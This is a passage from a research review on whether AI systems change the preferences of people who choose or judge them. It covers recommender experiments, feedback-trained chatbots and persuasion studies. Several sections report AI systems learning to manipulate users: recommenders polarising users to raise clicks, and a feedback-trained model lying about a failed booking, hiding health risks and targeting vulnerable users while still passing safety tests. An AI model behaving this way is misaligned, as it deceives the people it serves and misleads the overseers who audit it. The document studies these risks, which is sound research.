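Panels of AI judges were more fragile. The researchers set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to hold a true general belief and others a false one. When a panel had to reach consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Copies in the minority gave up their answer 53.8 percent of the time, and copies in the majority only 5.1 percent of the time. When consensus wasn't required, copies in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (25.8 against 17.7 percent). This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas.

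Mixed panels of seven judges also improved with deliberation, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The researchers varied the models and the personas together, so the result doesn't show which kind of variety helped. The uniform panels failed because a majority vote can't correct an error that the judges share, however many judges there are, just as adding candidates with the same bias doesn't remove that bias.

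### Why AI judges gained less

Debate didn't reliably help AI judges even when they worked alone. Across more than 75,000 AI judgments, Carro and colleagues found effects in both directions. When the judges weren't instructed to hold a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a decline that just missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent under the same condition.

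One likely reason is that debate is most useful when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models mostly knew the answers, so a debate could do little except give equal time to the false answer. The small models may have been too weak to tell good arguments from bad. When the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief, some of the later errors may have come from following that instruction, because the prompt included instructions both to answer from that perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons.

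Rahman and colleagues had better results. AI judges with personas modelled on the human participants reached 78.5 percent accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1 percent for the participants. The two studies used different claims, models and ways of giving a model a point of view, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Because a debate can help one model and mislead another, a developer who wants to replace human judges with AI judges would at least need to test the particular model.

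### Disputes without a right answer

In both studies with human judges, every question had a correct answer. The debater defending it could point to facts, and the researchers could count how many people ended up closer to the truth. Like a fact-check, such a debate can correct what a selector believes about the candidates. Its effect on the weight she gives each criterion is much less clear, because there may be no correct weight for either debater to appeal to.

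Most arguments about what to value contain factual claims, and a rival can correct those. If one firm told buyers that a warm manner doesn't make a model less accurate, a competitor could cite the higher error rates that Ibrahim and colleagues measured in warm models. But a buyer who knows the size of the trade-off still has to decide how much she cares about it, and the evidence on human framing is probably a better guide to that decision than the evidence on debate. In framing studies, the argument people find stronger tends to win, and often the one they heard last or chose to listen to.

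The debates were also much fairer than most contests. The same model argued both sides, with the same number of turns and the same word limit, and every judge read both. A debater who could write ten times as much, or who had known the judge for a year, might win for reasons unrelated to the truth, but neither experiment tested this.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying a dispute over values. Four language models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether duty should come before retribution. The judge was another language model, so the results can't show how people would respond. None of these three studies had two AI systems try to persuade the same person about what to value or whom to vote for.

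The researchers first established each model's position by repeating and rewording every question and keeping only the questions that drew consistent answers. Models were more persuasive when they defended their own positions. But a different model, which compared pairs of arguments without seeing the rest of the debate, rated the arguments against a model's own position as better, especially for clarity and relevance. So even AI judges may disagree about which argument is stronger, depending on how the arguments are presented to them. Speaking second also gave a debater a significant advantage, because its last argument went unanswered.

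Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge's outlook to a model and let it choose a side. They wrote each description to conflict with the position the model had given earlier. The models tended to choose the side that matched the judge's outlook. The experiment still produced a debate because the researchers assigned the opposite side to the other model.

Persuaders in a market or an election choose their own sides. If two firms learn that a customer leans towards companionship over privacy, both may praise companionship, and she will hear the same argument twice. A firm that expects to lose on companionship has a reason to talk about privacy instead, but only if it thinks she will listen and can be won over before her opinion becomes hard to change.

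## Do systems trained to be chosen learn to change the chooser?

An AI debater has a few hundred words to change one judgment and gains nothing from what the judge does afterwards. A recommender system, which decides what a person sees next on a video site or news feed, may serve the same person thousands of times. If its training rewards later clicks as well as the next one, it can raise its score either by finding what the person already likes or by making the person easier to please.

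Suppose a system shows a user one item per round. She clicks on a calm item with probability 0.50, however many she has seen. She clicks on a provocative item with probability 0.40 at first, and each one she sees raises that probability by 0.02, up to 0.60.

| Rounds | Expected clicks if all items are calm | Expected clicks if all items are provocative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
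| 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 16.9 |

A system that counts only the next click never shows her a provocative item, but one that counts 30 rounds does better by accepting fewer clicks early on, because it earns 0.60 every round from the eleventh onward. To learn this, the system only has to try both strategies and get credit for clicks that come late enough. It doesn't need a concept of taste, and nobody has to intend to change hers.

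If the chance of a click measures how much she likes an item, 30 provocative items are worth 12 to her and 30 calm ones 15, judged by her starting tastes. Judged by her final tastes, the provocative items are worth 18. So getting the provocative items instead of the calm ones leaves her 3 worse off by her starting tastes and 3 better off by her final ones.

The calculation also depends on how long she stays. If she is likely to leave for a rival within ten rounds, calm items are the better choice for the firm, because the rival would benefit from any change the firm had made to her tastes. Easy switching might therefore protect her tastes as well as get her a better offer. A firm whose users hardly ever leave has more reason to try to change them.

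### Selection can replace foresight

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that recommenders trained on long-term rewards might learn to change people's interests and beliefs. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that the obvious precaution, training only on immediate rewards, can fail. They call an incentive hidden if a system does not act on it, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal such incentives.

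One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only its current score should never cooperate, and ordinary learners of this kind almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, even though none of them took future rounds into account. A learner that cooperated had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it received the extra point, scored well, and was copied.

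A firm that tests several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the most returning users does something similar. It could select a version that changes its users even if no version plans beyond its next answer.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article raised her interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. A candidate can thus get friendlier selectors by driving away people who are hard to please, without changing anyone's mind. The scoring model leaves this out because it has only one selector.

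The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit later from the changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the simulated news recommender. A user who switches between providers rotates them in much the same way, so switching may protect her tastes less than the arithmetic above suggests.

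### Polarise first, serve later

In *Hidden Incentives*, the recommender changed its users more or less as a by-product of selection. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that could learn a multi-step strategy. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, to get as many clicks as possible. A strongly left-wing user started with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. Each time she saw a right-wing article, she became more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 0.75.

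With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. It spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they already liked, because nothing it showed them changed their tastes. It treated partisan users who were not in its training the same way as those who were.

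The polarising strategy gained surprisingly little. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards, though its random phase must also have polarised users somewhat. Yet the system learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it. A firm therefore can't assume that its recommender won't change people's opinions just because doing so brings little extra reward.

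Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something else had its recommendations not affected users' later preferences. Lukes also used a counterfactual, but this one concerns what the system would have done rather than what the person would have wanted, so a researcher can apply it without knowing anyone's real interests. The test shows whether a strategy depends on changing people, but not whether the change is bad for them. It is easy to apply directly only in a simulation, since nobody can switch off a real platform's influence and retrain the system.

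### Putting a price on the change

Rewarding a recommender only for matching the tastes a user arrived with would lock her into them, even if she developed new interests on her own. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to allow for such changes by scoring each recommender against three sets of tastes: those its users currently had, those they had started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. The last set is meant to approximate how tastes change "naturally", when recommendations aren't optimized for any goal.

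They then compared recommenders that maximised immediate engagement with ones that maximised engagement over a longer period. They trained one version of each on engagement alone and another on all three scores, which in effect penalised the recommender for changing its users.

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By starting tastes | By "natural" tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
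| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its selections had a value of slightly less than zero when judged by users' starting tastes. It had moved most users to a narrow range of tastes where their choices were more predictable. The short-sighted recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

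The penalty kept users much closer to where they had started. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30 percent. That would matter to a company that depends on advertising, which might lose money to rivals if it alone adopted the penalty.

Before a firm can apply such a penalty, it has to predict how a new recommender would change people, using records of what they chose under old ones. The researchers trained a model to do this on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. It ranked the long-term recommenders correctly, so an auditor could have used it to identify the worst one. But it overestimated how well the bad ones did. The worst had a true total of 3.36, and the model estimated 7.17.

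The "natural" baseline is also questionable, because there may be no uninfluenced taste to compare with. A random feed influences people too, and Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people always form their preferences partly through the tools and institutions they use.

All three studies used simulated users, and the researchers designed those users to be changeable. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The experiments are good evidence that systems can learn through training to change users when that is possible, but they can't show how easily real people change.

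### Experiments on real feeds

The largest field experiments come from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a feed in reverse chronological order for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms than people who kept the normal feed, which suggests the algorithm was good at holding their attention. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But their political knowledge, polarisation and the other main attitudes in the study didn't change significantly.

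In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut what people saw from sources that shared their politics by about a third. The participants saw more from the other side, but their attitudes showed no detectable change on any of eight measures. This counts against the mechanism that Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their simulated users, at least on Facebook over a few months.

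Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues rearranged the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Some people saw more posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw fewer. Feelings towards the other party moved by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose what to promote, so the result shows that a feed can change attitudes but not that a feed trained for engagement would learn to do so.

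*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions, including on which policies should take priority. Users who switched the algorithm off did not move back. The researchers attribute this to users continuing to follow conservative activists they had started following because of the algorithm. Switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly affect party identification or feelings towards the other party.

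This asymmetry may help to explain the null result at Meta. Nearly everyone in that experiment must already have used the algorithmic feed for years, so it could test whether the feed's influence wears off within three months of switching it off, but not whether the feed had influenced people in the first place. The change in policy priorities on X matters more for the present question than a change in polarisation would, because priorities are close to the weights in the scoring model.

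Even so, X's algorithm may have shifted people's views without having learned that doing so increases engagement. It promoted conservative posts, and seeing a lot of them could shift people's views whatever the reason for showing them. To test the incentive, a platform would have to compare a feed trained on the next click with one trained on clicks months later and measure how each affects its users, which none of these four experiments did.

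### Models trained to win an audience

Language models can write their own messages instead of choosing among other people's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win approval in three kinds of contest. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

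The audience consisted of 20 personas played by another model, GPT-4o-mini. The personas came from a collection of character descriptions, and the paper's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona read two messages, commented on them and picked one. The first training method trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The second also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

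El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained original. The gain in the table is the trained model's win rate minus 50 percent. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misleading sales claims, numbers that weren't in the source (which El and Zou call disinformation), populist language, and encouragement of unsafe acts.

| Contest | Model and training | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading claims or disinformation (% of messages) | Populist language or unsafe encouragement (% of messages) |
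|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, choices | 0.08 | 0.91 → 1.43 | not measured |
| Sales | Qwen, choices and comments | 0.52 | 0.91 → 1.27 | not measured |
| Sales | Llama, choices | 6.26 | 2.28 → 2.41 | not measured |
| Sales | Llama, choices and comments | 5.93 | 2.28 → 2.60 | not measured |
| Elections | Qwen, choices | 2.41 | 5.70 → 6.97 | 26.69 → 30.01 |
| Elections | Qwen, choices and comments | 3.04 | 5.70 → 7.23 | 26.69 → 29.87 |
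| Elections | Llama, choices | 4.16 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 23.02 → 24.45 |
| Elections | Llama, choices and comments | 4.87 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media | Qwen, choices | 5.44 | 1.66 → 3.97 | 1.60 → 1.69 |
| Social media | Qwen, choices and comments | 7.51 | 1.66 → 4.79 | 1.60 → 1.86 |
| Social media | Llama, choices | 2.82 | 7.78 → 6.64 | 0.98 → 1.24 |
| Social media | Llama, choices and comments | 2.43 | 7.78 → 5.53 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

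In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 4.9-point gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric, but the gain comes from a Llama model and the increases from a Qwen model. That Llama model produced 26.2 percent more disinformation and 8.5 percent more populist rhetoric, while that Qwen model gained only 2.4 points.

Percentage increases also make rare events look common. Qwen's misleading sales claims rose by 57 percent, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, and the model won hardly any more sales than before. The disinformation check is rather crude. It flagged a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would also have flagged a true figure that came from elsewhere.

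On social media, Llama gained approval even though its disinformation fell by 14.7 or 28.9 percent, depending on the training method. When the researchers repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the trained models again won more contests. Misleading sales claims and populist language increased again, by an average of 18 and 19 percent respectively. But across the other three measures, the problem became less common in 7 of 12 comparisons, so what the models learned evidently depended on the audience.

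To check one result with real people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by the original Llama and one by the version trained on choices and comments. The participants preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 judgments, or 56.2 percent, close to what the simulation had predicted. Each participant made about 24 judgments, but the significance test treats them all as independent, so it overstates how certain the result is. The check covered only sales, and it doesn't show whether people preferred the misleading pitches to the honest ones.

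The audience personas stayed the same throughout this experiment. The candidates learned to adapt to the audience's tastes, sometimes by deceiving it, but did not change those tastes. Populist language might prime real voters, but the researchers recorded which message the audience chose, not how much weight it gave to each criterion. El and Zou suggest that models that get better at producing what people like could, in the long run, shape what people like, but their experiment did not test this.

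### Training on users' approval

In one respect, an older experiment comes closer to changing the chooser. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already gone through safety training, and in most tests it behaved well at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

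In one test, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" While the lie changes what the user believes, the question about the weather can change what she wants, and a user who no longer wants to go has no reason to complain about the failed booking.

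In another test, users were undecided about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users tried it. The model was earning approval by first changing the people who gave it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but it has the same structure as the example of the calm and provocative items, because in both the reward depends on what the user has become.

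Most people would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers ran a version of their therapy test in which only 2 percent of users did. They gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. An auditor who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none from the vulnerable group. If all the users voted on whether to keep the model, the 98 percent who received sensible advice could honestly vote for it.

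The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could mislead developers who relied on them. Using other AI models to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

A system that remembers its users would have far more information about them than the short descriptions in this experiment provided. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become part of what the user wants. The paper presents this as a risk of the personalised models it recommends, but does not measure it. The simulated recommender, which polarised partisans but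 not centrists, shows how such a system might work, since it changed only the people it could gain from changing.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot that said goodbye more often after it was trained to earn "love" reactions from users. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72 percent of the original model's messages, in 2 percent after moderate training and in 2.8 percent after more aggressive training. Users tended to send a "love" reaction at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The chatbot was gaming a fixed signal, and this seems to have made it quicker to end conversations, whereas people usually fear that systems trained on engagement will prolong them.

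OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days, after many users complained. Users could notice the difference because the model changed overnight while their own standards stayed the same.

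## How persuasive are AI systems, and can they move criteria?

A system trained on ratings learns only indirectly what wins people over. An AI system can also argue with people directly, and researchers have compared its persuasiveness with that of people who argue for a living. A superhuman persuader is a system that changes minds more reliably than the best human persuaders under comparable conditions. Some existing systems may already qualify, depending on which conditions count as comparable.

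### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

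The researchers recruited highly skilled human persuaders and helped them prepare. They invited the top performers from a tournament among 1,154 online workers, along with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point.

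| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching helped a little more than the last two rows suggest. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared each group only with the AI in its own experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. But the debaters improved by 1.0 point, a change small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's 13.9 points. The highest was 9.9, for a coached debater.

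Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human from one of the groups. This suggests that the averages don't come only from nudging people who already half agreed.

In the fourth experiment, which used real money, eighteen canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI got more people to give and also got larger gifts from those who gave. Canvassers might do better face to face, which none of the four experiments tested.

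### Speed and quantity

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that wrote about as much as a debater and took as long. The difference in persuasiveness between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

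So the AI was more persuasive than the best humans if we count speed as part of the skill, and equally persuasive if we don't. The distinction makes little difference to the person being persuaded, since nobody slows the AI down in ordinary use.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the speed matters because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims.

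The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

### Voters, policies and accuracy

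Two other large sets of experiments appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* on policies and one in *Nature* on elections. In the *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a model persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size, which OpenAI had refined differently after the main training, differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model information about the user added only 0.4 points.

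The researchers also tried eight strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive, but it made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 percent of the claims by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, with about 30 percent of claims inaccurate.

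The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who co-wrote both December papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the 2026 experiments, though, whether participants thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

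The researchers made a small open model much more persuasive with a method that a campaign with a modest budget could also use. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change opinions, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of the small model, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

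*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which voters talked to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, people who heard the case for Kamala Harris were 3.1 points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who heard the case for Donald Trump. The case for Trump raised his figure by 2.2 points compared with people who heard the case for Harris. The effects were 8.4 and 9.8 points in Canada and 9.5 and 6.3 in Poland. These figures overstate the effect of a single conversation because they compare people who heard opposing cases. Compared with before the conversation, the case for Harris raised intentions to vote for her by 2.1 points, and the case for Trump raised intentions to vote for him by 1.4.

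Facts mattered less consistently here. In Canada, telling the AI not to use them cut the gain for Pierre Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, but it made no significant difference for Mark Carney or either Polish candidate. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so this knowledge is evidently not enough to prevent persuasion.

### AI against campaign advertisements

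*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, a 30-to-60-second video advertisement raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four models raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

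The other comparison is less direct. Because of a fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video against a higher minimum wage, so Chen and colleagues adjusted an estimate from an earlier experiment to fit the new sample. The adjusted estimate for the video was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment, which included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had no advertisement.

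The chatbots also had more time than a video does. In the median conversation of the first experiment, the chatbot wrote 614 words, enough for several minutes of reading. The comparison therefore shows what a campaign gains from each person who pays attention to the end, and watching a video takes much less attention.

Chen and colleagues found no general benefit from telling models to use information. For GPT-5, the instruction cut the effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers didn't change opinions more, but those that suggested concrete actions, such as signing a petition, were associated with larger changes. This is only a correlation, and a model may suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind. Still, these findings make it doubtful that giving more facts is the best method for every model.

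Ordinary advertising also looks far more powerful in this setting than in the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman reviewed. Opinions on a single policy are probably easier to move than votes. But much of the gap must arise because participants are paid to watch the ads and are asked their opinion immediately afterwards. The results for AI need to be adjusted downward for similar reasons, by an unknown amount.

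### Beliefs or weights?

All these experiments measured a verdict, such as agreement with a policy, a voting intention or a donation. A change in the verdict doesn't show whether the AI changed a person's beliefs or the weight they give each consideration.

Suppose a voter judges a higher minimum wage by its effects on pay, with a weight of 0.6, and on jobs, with a weight of 0.4. She thinks it is good for pay (0.8) and bad for jobs (0.2), so her total is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. A chatbot could raise the total to 0.66 by convincing her that the policy is less harmful to jobs, which would move her jobs score from 0.2 to 0.45. It could also leave both beliefs unchanged and talk about pay until she gives it a weight of 0.77. Either change would show up as a gain of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

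The evidence on strategies suggests that AI systems persuade more by changing beliefs than by appealing to values. In the 2025 experiments on policies, supplying facts worked best, while moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds, did worse than simply instructing the AI to persuade. But facts can also change how much weight people give a criterion. Someone who has just read 37 claims about hospital waiting times will probably think more about waiting times.

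Before the conversations, Lin and colleagues asked voters how important candidates' policies were to their decision. In the American experiment, they also varied whether the AI talked about policy or personality, and the effect on votes was about the same either way. Asking about the importance of policy again after the conversations would test priming directly, since voters who had talked about personality might then care less about policy.

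### Experiments on moral judgments and values

Three smaller studies come closer to testing whether AI can move criteria. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then secretly tried to change some of their ratings. When it argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and when it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed other things.

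The chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings might have drifted there anyway, although Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out. The bigger limitation here is that a rating of one act is a verdict, which can change without any change in the criteria behind it. The conversations also had no consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish people, which we might expect to change if participants' values had changed.

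Process dissociation uses a person's answers to many dilemmas to estimate separately how much they care about moral rules and how much they care about consequences. One answer isn't enough, because someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save five may care a great deal about the rule against killing or rather little about the number of deaths. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 124 people who discussed 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued from moral rules and the other from consequences.

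Each version strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Afterwards the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in concern for rules and 0.98 in concern for consequences. This is the strongest evidence here that an AI can deliberately change how people weigh moral considerations. But participants were tested on the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed with the AI, so they could have remembered its conclusions without changing their principles. Lyu and colleagues also report effects on judgments of public policies in a second experiment, which makes that explanation less likely.

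In the third study, *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the chatbots were instructed not to recommend anything or promote any value. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to write advice on three dilemmas, such as whether to move to another city for a better job when one's partner prefers to stay. Before writing about the second dilemma, three quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed summary written by AI.

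After each dilemma, participants rated on a six-point scale how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from her scores, so that someone who rated everything 5 and someone who rated everything 3 would count as having the same priorities. They then calculated

$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4\,OC + 3\,SE}{7} - \frac{5\,CO + 5\,ST}{10}$$

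where $OC$ stands for openness to change, $SE$ for self-enhancement (success and power), $CO$ for conservation (security and tradition) and $ST$ for self-transcendence (concern for others). The numbers in the formula are the numbers of questions about each. Like the weights in the scoring model, this measure captures how much one thing matters relative to another.

Compared with people who read the summary, those who talked to a model shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points, mainly because self-enhancement rose. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference was close to zero. This looks like priming, which nobody intended. Models from three competing companies moved people in the same direction, so switching among them would not have cancelled the effect, just as competition between AIs doesn't cancel a bias they share.

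Participants' opinions of the AI did not predict how far they shifted, so asking users whether they like or trust a system would not have identified the people it influenced. Because the researchers did not score which course of action the advice favoured, the experiment can't show whether the shift changed anyone's decision. Each group had only 50 people.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effects shrank considerably within months, and the only one from an AI that wasn't meant to persuade had disappeared by the next task.

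| Source | Outcome | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Agreement with policies, GPT-4o | Full effect | 36–42% of it after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Agreement with policies, AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Agreement with policies, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months (not significant) |
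| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | AI's lead over canvassers in donations | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence after about 4.5 months (not significant) |
| Lyu and colleagues | Concern for rules, gap between groups | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Concern for consequences, gap between groups | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 after two weeks |
| Rahman, Sadek and Desai | Value priorities | 0.37–0.51 standard deviations | Near zero one task later |

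The moral ratings that Teng and colleagues collected are an exception, since the changes were as large after two weeks as on the first day. Only 47 people took part in the follow-up, so the result needs to be replicated.

All the figures describe what is left of one or a few conversations. People consult an assistant again and again, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) leave open whether repeated conversations add up. Suppose each conversation moves someone by $m$ points, and a share $r$ of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total just after each one approaches

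$$\frac{m}{1-r}.$$

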